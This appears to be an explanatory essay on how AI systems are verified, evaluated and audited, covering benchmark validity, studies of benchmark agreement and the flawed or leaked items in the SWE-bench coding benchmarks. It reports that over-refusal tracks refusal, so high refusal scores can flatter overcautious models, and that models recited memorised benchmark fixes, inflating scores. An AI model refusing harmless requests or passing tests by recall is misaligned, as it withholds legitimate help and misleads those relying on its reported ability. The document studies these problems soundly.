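# AI verification, evaluation and auditing, and why benchmark scores say little about deployed systems

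## What verification, evaluation and auditing each ask

AI verification, evaluation and auditing are ways of finding out whether an AI system and the organization behind it deserve people's trust. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, while evaluation means measuring or analyzing what a system or its makers do. An auditor does both in a structured way, against stated criteria, and reports a conclusion to people who could not have done the work themselves. Buyers, insurers, regulators and the public can all use such conclusions because the companies that build AI keep much of the relevant detail private.

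The evidence that most often reaches those people is a benchmark score, usually the share of a fixed set of test questions that an AI model answered correctly. A buyer can learn little from even an accurate score about the product they plan to use, partly because the test usually measures the model rather than the product.

### Model, system, deployment, organization

In an invented example, a medical clinic receives more messages from patients than its nurses can read at once. A software company sells the clinic an assistant that labels each message urgent, same-day or routine, and the nurses work through the queue in that order. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce and classify language. The software company buys access to the model from its developer and has not trained any AI of its own.

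An assessor could examine four things. The *model* is the trained network alone. The *system* is the assistant, which consists of the model, the software company's written instructions, the link to patients' records, a filter that stops the assistant from giving medical advice, and the screen on which the nurses see the labels. The *deployment* is that system in use at this clinic, by these nurses, to decide whom to call first. The *organization* is whoever builds or runs any of this, including its security, staff and way of deciding that a product is safe enough to release. The three organizations in this example are the model's developer, the software company and the clinic.

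Each level can have faults that tests of the level below would not find. A capable model can be part of a badly instructed assistant, and a good assistant can be used in a clinic where no one checks the queue after six in the evening. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of an entire system or company from a test of one component in isolation. The paper argues for outside audits of the leading AI developers, and several of its nearly fifty authors work for bodies that assess such companies, so they have an interest in whether such audits are adopted. The error is real whether or not one accepts that remedy. The paper also points out that a model can do harm before it reaches any customer, or without ever reaching one, so even good tests of released products leave part of the organization unexamined.

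Knowledge is divided in the same way. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a future standard on AI testing, describes this as a supply-chain problem. The model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will apply it. The end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. In the example, the developer has never seen a message from the clinic's patients, nor has the clinic seen the model's training data.

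### From item to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. In a benchmark for sorting medical messages, one item might be a short text from a patient whose chest has felt tight since morning, with three labels to choose from and a correct answer, "urgent", that doctors agreed on beforehand. The tester gives the model the text and records its reply, and a grader decides whether the reply counts as correct. The grader can be a few lines of code if there is a single right answer to compare the reply with, but for open-ended tasks, such as writing back to the patient, it is a person or another AI model working from a list of criteria.

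Last, the tester combines the grades into a score. In the simplest case, each correct reply earns 1, each wrong reply earns 0, and the score is the average, so a model that gets 180 of 200 items right scores 90 percent. A reader can't tell from that score whether the 20 missed items were scattered across the set or were all of its heart attack cases.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers on how researchers evaluate AI and traces benchmarking to the "common task" method of the 1980s. Benchmarks work as controlled comparisons. If every system faces the same conditions, any difference in results must come from the systems themselves. This makes benchmarks useful for ranking models and tracking progress over the years. However, each result is specific to one collection of items, and the conditions the testers hold constant need not resemble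 those of any workplace.

Evaluators also use methods other than benchmarks. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful or forbidden output. Testers commonly report the worst results they find, whereas a benchmark score is an average. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people working with an AI system to similar people working without it. In a field study, observers follow the system where people actually use it.

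These methods are much rarer in the literature. Burden and colleagues class 72 of the papers they reviewed, or 57 percent, as benchmarking and 13 as safety tests of the red-teaming kind, while only four measure real-world impact. They picked papers for variety and concede that benchmarks may be overrepresented, so the proportions are rough. The rarer methods can find things that no benchmark could. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025) describes an open-ended study in which the developers of a hospital's AI system worked with social scientists to see what happened when it was introduced on the wards. The study showed how much depended on the nurses, who had to interpret the system's recommendations and pass them on, a step that benchmark items don't include.

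### How the terms nest

Brundage and colleagues define *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their examples are checking a developer's figure for the computing power used in training, a published evaluation result, and a claim that a safeguard works. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organizations that operate them. *Assessment* covers both, however informal the effort and whatever information it uses, so a journalist who spends an afternoon trying to confuse a chatbot is assessing it. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organization, including its records, technology, conduct and public statements, to assure others that the organization's information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

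Verification and evaluation overlap in practice. A developer that publishes a benchmark score is reporting an evaluation, and an outsider who reruns the test to check the score is verifying a claim by carrying out an evaluation. A verifier starts with a claim and concludes that it is true, that it is false, or that the evidence does not settle it, whereas an evaluator starts with a property of interest and produces a description, which may well include things nobody claimed or denied.

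NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) shows why that difference matters in practice. It is part of a study of AI accountability by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Checking a company's own claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and consumer-protection law often provides a remedy when a commercial claim is false. An inquiry with its own criteria can cover matters the company left out, such as whether a system's outputs discriminate unlawfully. Checking claims therefore rewards companies that promise little about their products, because a verifier has less to disprove.

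An audit adds criteria, independence and a conclusion that others can rely on. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards bodies' general vocabulary for testing and certification, an audit determines how far the thing being audited meets specified requirements. Someone must define those requirements before the audit begins, or the auditor will not know what information to collect.

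The definitions agree less on independence. The general definition from Brundage and colleagues requires only a qualified party. They require an outsider for what they call frontier AI auditing, which covers companies whose AI is at or within a year of the state of the art. In these audits, third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. Most readers of an audit's conclusion cannot repeat the work behind it, so they rely largely on the auditor's independence. How much confidence the conclusion deserves also depends on the auditor's access and effort, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels to reflect this.

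### Rival usages

Many engineers would object to these definitions because software engineering distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks that a product matches its specification, while validation checks that it meets the customer's need. Suppose the clinic's specification requires the assistant to label as urgent every message that contains the words "chest pain". The assistant always does this, so it passes verification. But when a patient writes that it feels as if someone is standing on her ribs, the assistant files the message as routine, and so the product fails validation.

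NIST adopts the terms verification and validation, with definitions from an international standard on quality management, but reverses the hierarchy by making evaluation the broadest term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods for doing them. One of NIST's examples of testing is scoring an AI system on how many inputs from a specified dataset receive the standard response, which is effectively a benchmark. Under NIST's definitions, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the particular organization's needs. A model's developer does not have that knowledge for each of its customers, so a developer working alone could not validate its model for a particular clinic, whatever its benchmark scores.

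The ISO/IEC definitions fall somewhere between the two. Verification means confirming that a claim about a past event or an existing result is true, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean, while validation means confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A company that advertises a "verified" assistant could therefore mean that the product matches a specification the buyer has never read, or that somebody confirmed one stated fact about it. The definitions are still unsettled. When NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, the first item in its request for comments was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

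Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, avoids the argument over terms by placing every assessment on two scales, scope and independence. The broadest assessments are exploratory, such as interviews with people whom a system might affect. Structured assessments are narrower and follow a list of known harms. Focused ones pursue a single harm by several methods, and specific ones, the narrowest, apply a defined metric or requirement. Independence ranges from a developer's review of its own product to a review by an outsider who may ask anything and publish the answer.

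The scales are most helpful with a term like red teaming. Some people use it for an open search for unforeseen harms, which calls for many different testers who are free to choose what they try. Others use it for a trial of one particular safeguard, which calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. Either exercise could satisfy a law that simply requires red teaming. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, is more precise. Bogen (2025) explains in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that the law prescribes a specific measure of bias, so people can compare audit results across companies, but the audits are poorly suited to finding a form of discrimination that the measure does not cover. The two scales do not provide a threshold above which an exercise deserves to be called an audit, and anyone who writes such a law needs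 one.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. On their account, an audit concentrates on a system's outcomes, mostly takes place after release, and is meant to find fault. Assurance also covers the process that produced the outcomes, runs from design onward, and is meant to lead to improvements. They treat auditing as one large element of assurance and acknowledge that other researchers already use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

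Kim and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues mostly about what to call the work. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose examine a company's governance, continue through development and deployment, and end in recommendations, so Kim and colleagues could reasonably call them assurance. But Kim and colleagues use "assurance" to mean something that people do, whereas the "assurance level" in Brundage and colleagues is the degree of confidence that an audit's findings deserve.

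### First, second and third parties

Who carries out an assessment matters as much as what it is called. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. A first party provides the object or is itself the object. A second party has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include purchasers, consumer organizations and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. A consultant hired by a software company to conduct its internal audit under its direction is still a first party, because control matters more than employment.

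Writers on AI often use the labels differently. In the scheme that Bogen reports from the research literature, a reviewer who has a contract with the company under review is second-party, though researchers have found such reviewers hard to distinguish from third parties. Kim and colleagues define third-party work as work by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include an employee from another department of the same company, whom the ISO/IEC standard would classify as first-party.

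The label alone is therefore weak evidence of independence. Bogen lists more informative things to check: whether the company controls which systems the assessor sees and which questions the assessor may ask, whether it can withhold the findings, and whether the assessor hopes for more business from it or similar companies. However, an outsider with no ties to the company may speak freely but lack the technical access needed to check a claim, or any way to tell whether the company's data are accurate.

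### Questions for the clinic's assistant

Each practice puts a different question to the assistant that sorts the patients' messages.

| Practice | Question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | What share of a fixed set of medical questions does the purchased model answer correctly? |
| Verification | Does the assistant run on the version of the model that the software company names in its contract? |
| Evaluation of the system | On messages like those this clinic receives, how often does the assistant label an urgent one as routine? |
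| Adversarial testing | Can a patient word a trivial request so that it goes to the top of the queue? |
| Trial or field study | Do patients with urgent problems hear from a nurse sooner than they would without the assistant? |
| Audit | Do the organizations involved meet a stated standard of safety and security, on evidence that an outsider can trust? |

Even if the software company's statement about the version is true, the clinic still does not know the error rate, because the version in the contract may sort messages badly. An error rate from last spring is a poor guide if the company has since switched to a cheaper model, and the clinic will learn of the switch only if someone checks. Even a low, current error rate does not show whether patients hear back sooner. After a few false alarms, the nurses may stop trusting the labels and go back to reading messages in order of arrival, and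 then the assistant's accuracy no longer affects patients' care.

An audit does not answer the other questions either. An auditor could find that the software company fully complies with the chosen standard even though the standard has no requirement about urgent messages that end up in the wrong pile. Brundage and colleagues also hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model, or the system around it, has had its own audit. The clinic also cannot rely on the developer's audit alone, because the auditor examined a company that has never seen the clinic's queue. For high-risk settings like this, Brundage and colleagues call for assessing the deployment itself as well as auditing the developer.

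## How a concept becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark's designers usually want to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as a model's ability to reason. They pick tasks that seem to require that ability, count the correct answers and report the count as a measure of it. Even an exact count can be weak evidence about reasoning. Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests in the 1950s, and AI researchers have borrowed their term *construct validity*, which means the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept people use it to measure.

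### From word problems to a claim about reasoning

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. One of its examples is GSM8K, a 2021 set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to read a word problem and give a short answer. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 rolls in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each. The model must work out how much she took in, which is 108 dollars. The metric is exact match, so the grader compares the model's final number with the stored answer and ignores the working. The claim is what people conclude from the score. GSM8K's designers wrote that the problems are useful for probing "the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

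Something can go wrong at each step. To solve the baker's problem, a model has to interpret the story, choose the right operations and multiply correctly, and it loses the point if it fails at any of these. The designers gave their own model a calculator because they knew that arithmetic slips could obscure the result. The calculator is not part of the benchmark, so testers who leave it out run a slightly different test. Bean and colleagues would rather let the model answer with an expression, such as (12 + 24) × 3, and have the grading program calculate the result. Exact match also gives full marks to a model that has memorized the answer. Models have scored markedly lower on newly written problems of the same type, probably because their training data included GSM8K problems.

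Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general, because its designers did not explain how grade-school mathematics relates to that broader ability. How well a score supports a claim can therefore depend on how broad the claim is.

### Kinds of validity

A benchmark has *content validity* if its items cover every important part of the concept. GSM8K's problems need only basic arithmetic, so they cover little of what a mathematician would call mathematical reasoning. Other gaps are harder to spot. The AIME, an American school competition whose questions some benchmarks reuse, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on them doesn't measure how well it handles large numbers, which have given language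 models trouble.

*Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people will use the system, and *predictive validity* is how well the score forecasts the system's performance later or elsewhere. A benchmark can have either without the other. Artificial puzzles might rank models in the same order as an accounting firm would after using them for a month, while a test built from realistic invoices might fail to do so, for instance if every model got full marks.

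The remaining kinds of validity depend on how a benchmark's scores relate to scores on other tests. A benchmark has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different concepts. If GSM8K scores followed scores on a history quiz as closely as they followed scores on another mathematics test, they would be evidence of skill at tests in general and wouldn't show that GSM8K measures mathematics in particular.

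*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that before making this comparison, researchers should state which abilities their theory predicts will be related. In its example, reasoning should be related to working memory but not to social intelligence. Without such a prediction, researchers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.7 between reasoning and knowledge tests is a sign of a bad test or what they should expect.

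### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how often designers give evidence for what their benchmarks measure. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189 papers, and an AI model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

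Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English, while 40.7 percent used at least some tasks that their designers had constructed for the purpose. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Of all the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

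That last figure is generous because it counts any evidence, including an argument that the tasks look like real programming work. Only 35.2 percent of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, a first step in checking convergent validity. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and everything since 2024.

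A benchmark may be good even if its designers never showed that it was. To find out, someone has to run many models on many benchmarks and see how the scores relate to each other.

### Do tests of the same concept agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Seventeen benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure safety concepts, such as social bias and refusing harmful requests. Because designers describe their aims in different words, the researchers gave each benchmark one of eleven shared labels. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely outscored the typical one, and another four that appeared to rank models by how well they followed instructions on answer format.

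They ranked the models from best to worst on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks, then compared the rankings two at a time using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should agree closely, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark.

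Except for summarization, the capability benchmarks agreed with each other just as well when their labels differed as when they matched, with a difference in average correlation of 0.00. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with a shared label, and for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer could choose a "bias" benchmark that its model does well on and pass over another that would rank the model near the bottom.

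Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on older and newer models separately, with much the same results.

| Average rank correlation, or difference between two averages | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks with the same label, minus safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Capability benchmarks with the same label, minus capability benchmarks with different labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
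| Refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Accuracy on the bias test BBQ with reasoning benchmarks, minus the same with other bias benchmarks | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A ranking discards most of the information in the individual answers, so the researchers also worked with single items on the 37 benchmarks that have plain right and wrong answers. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

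P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of some trait and b is the difficulty of the item. A model whose level equals the difficulty has an even chance. For every pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. They then checked which version better predicted the hidden answers. Their measure was the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen correct answer as likelier to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate traits add nothing, this probability hardly changes.

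It rose by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. Separate traits were therefore no more necessary for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal with over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a high refusal score alone can make an overcautious model look better than it is. The gain from this pairing is evidence that over-refusal benchmarks measure something refusal benchmarks miss, as their designers intended.

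BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, fared worse. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Models' ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, but higher accuracy may only mean that the new model reasons better. This finding does not apply to BBQ's separate bias score.

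In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, the model guesses from a list of personal attributes whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the grader compares its guesses across race and gender. A model that knows more about actual inequality may produce larger gaps between groups and so receive a lower fairness score.

How a benchmark is built also affects which other benchmarks its scores agree with. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Part of the agreement between benchmarks for the same concept may therefore come from their use of multiple-choice questions, or from the kinds of answers an AI grader scores highly.

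Low agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because bias may be several things, and sound tests of different parts of it could rank models differently. A buyer who sees a single number labeled "bias" needs to know which part was tested.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Other researchers analyze all the benchmarks at once and ask how few underlying abilities could account for the scores. This is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test results. Models take the place of the people and tasks the place of the test questions, though *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive. In its simplest form the method assumes that

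x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a model's scores, and f is a shorter list of the model's levels on the hidden factors. L is a table of "loadings", which measure how strongly each factor affects each score, and e is the error specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. A program finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations between scores. If mathematics benchmarks all load on one factor and history benchmarks do not, researchers have some reason to speak of a mathematical ability.

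In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns, who also co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, applied this method to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, including sarcasm detection and keeping track of shuffled objects. A single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks had in common. Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the network, explained almost half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns suspected that the apparent general ability largely reflected size.

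He built an alternative in which size helps determine the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, since they can hardly fall below the level of guessing or rise above 100 percent. Instead of one dominant factor, he found three, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, to common sense and sarcasm, and to following many steps.

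Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion, but his results only partly support this. When he used the S-shaped curve and left size out, he got almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the curve alone was enough to break up the general factor. The new factors also still follow size about as closely as the old one did. His model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than its main rival, 1.16 against 1.47, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

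The number of abilities a study reports depends partly on the analyst's choices. Earlier studies used different models, tasks and rules for deciding which factors are large enough to keep, and they found one dominant factor, three factors or eight.

### The case for a general ability

A defender of benchmarks can argue that they take little computing and that anyone can repeat them. Desai and colleagues report about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their whole collection, less than half an hour for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. The defender can also cite these correlations. If one general ability lies behind most scores, it hardly matters that a reasoning test also measures knowledge. Every decent benchmark would then be a noisy measure of that ability, and the average of many would be a good measure, which a buyer could use to predict performance on untested tasks.

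Reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that usually rise together. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove a general dimension before comparing concepts, so the results for capability benchmarks do not rule this out.

Much evidence shows that benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single dimension explains 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 percent that researchers typically attribute to general intelligence in human testing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.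 It treats this figure both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a limitation of current evaluation, since many popular tests measure the same thing.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

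*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to just under 60 percent. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain this general factor, but the factor is less useful to a buyer choosing between models released around the same time than the headline correlations suggest.

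Zhu also tested how well the factor predicts benchmark scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or for tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one general factor or three factors. Three factors did better, but the gain was only about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A single index therefore loses little, which supports the defense. However, the index only predicted other benchmark scores from the same leaderboard, and the predictors included other work-like benchmarks. The study did not measure work that anyone paid for, which would require evidence from real use.

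Whether the prediction would extend to unfamiliar tasks depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, a clinic could expect a high-scoring model to sort patients' messages well even if no developer had ever thought of that job, but in the contingent world it could expect this only if someone had trained the model for something similar.

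The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller dimension of the scores. Models at one end do well at operating computers and completing office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This fits a company that has concentrated on some abilities and gained less in others, though the essay does not consider this strong evidence. A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer had trained for, but outsiders do not know what was in the training data.

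The defense is weakest on safety. Refusal and over-refusal scores move in opposite directions, so a single higher-is-better scale cannot represent both. Repeatability is also limited. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those of HELM, an established public collection of results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, where HELM's testers had shown the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. The sample is very small, but the comparison shows that a second tester can repeat a test only if they know how the first one ran it.

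### Errors in the validity checks

The checks themselves are software, and they can fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded everything that went wrong when they checked five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They altered the items to see whether the scores changed when they should. Relabelling the answer options should not affect the score, but changing the substance of a question often should.

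For two of the benchmarks, the model never received the new labels because the researchers had updated one file and not another. The results would have suggested that labels had no effect. Another program could interpret only 44 percent of one model's answers to a test of truthfulness and counted the rest as wrong. On CrowS-Pairs, which presents pairs of sentences to detect stereotypes, the software had stored the stereotyped sentence of each pair as the correct answer. One model's score of 0.99 therefore looked like near-perfect fairness when the model had chosen the stereotyped sentence almost every time.

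The researchers introduced one fault while fixing another. Their new grader for a test of hateful language looked for the two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most items it found neither and assigned a default label, so rewording the items appeared to have exactly zero effect.

Even where the software worked, one result was hard to interpret. On BBQ, one model scored 0.34 on questions with three options, about what it would get by guessing. Its score did not change when the researchers swapped the demographic details. A perfectly fair model's score should not change either, so the result could reflect fairness or guessing.

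Li and colleagues describe a single case study, and they do not claim that other kinds of validity check fail in the same ways. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned the status "confirmatory", because two of the six required checks existed only as proposals. They show that a wrong result can look entirely plausible in the final table. They ask anyone who produces validity evidence for regulators or buyers to publish a log of every fault found, including the number that readers would have seen if nobody had caught it.

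## Faulty tasks, faulty graders and leaked answers

A benchmark designed to measure the right concept can still produce wrong scores. Some items may have no fair answer, the grader may make mistakes, and the solutions may have leaked to the models. The best-documented case is a family of coding benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro as measures of coding ability, but had withdrawn both endorsements by July 2026.

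### Turning old software fixes into items

Open-source programmers do much of their work in public, often on the website GitHub. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, often with new tests, which are short programs that run the software and check what it does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made a benchmark from these records, using the issues as questions and the tests to grade the answers.

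SWE-bench collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had resolved an issue and altered the tests. It then kept only the changes where at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, which left 2,294 items. The model receives the issue and the old code, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. Its edit counts as correct if it passes the tests that used to fail and doesn't break the ones that already passed. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the items.

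The people who wrote those tests wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked, so they had no reason to allow for other ways of fixing the same bug. In an item from the software library scikit-learn, a user points out that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asks whether he is missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the model can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the item nearly impossible to solve.

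OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the items. Three people rated each item, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault. At least one rater found the issue too vague in 38.3 percent of items and the tests possibly unfair in 61.1 percent. In all, 68.3 percent failed the screening. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on them, compared with 16 percent on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy items, which may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible items rather than hard ones.

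### The audit of February 2026

The set still looked sound ten months later, when Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark was flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) found more faulty tasks. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

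In one of these items, a user wants more information in the diagrams that a program draws of code. The tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another item comes from a change that fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the task description mentions only one.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the hard items, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It amounts to 82 items, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, so there was little room for real progress.

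The audit also found that models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a popular tool for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or issues from memory. Given only the identification number of one item, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix.

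OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The audit establishes that there was a leak, but it does not report how many items the models could recite or estimate how many points this added to their scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid both problems. Its 1,865 items come from 41 projects, and the original fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. To make leaks less likely, they used public code only if its license obliges those who build on it to share their work on the same terms, which they expected to deter commercial AI developers from using it. They published 731 items and kept another 858 private. The remaining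 276 come from private code they bought from start-ups.

To make the tests fairer, Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each item and, where necessary, the function names used in the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, though a shorter description also gives the model less information about what to build. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the risk that hints benchmark designers derive from the original fix can give some of it away.

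The best score on the public items rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated to July 2026 by Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 items as suspicious. OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each item and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

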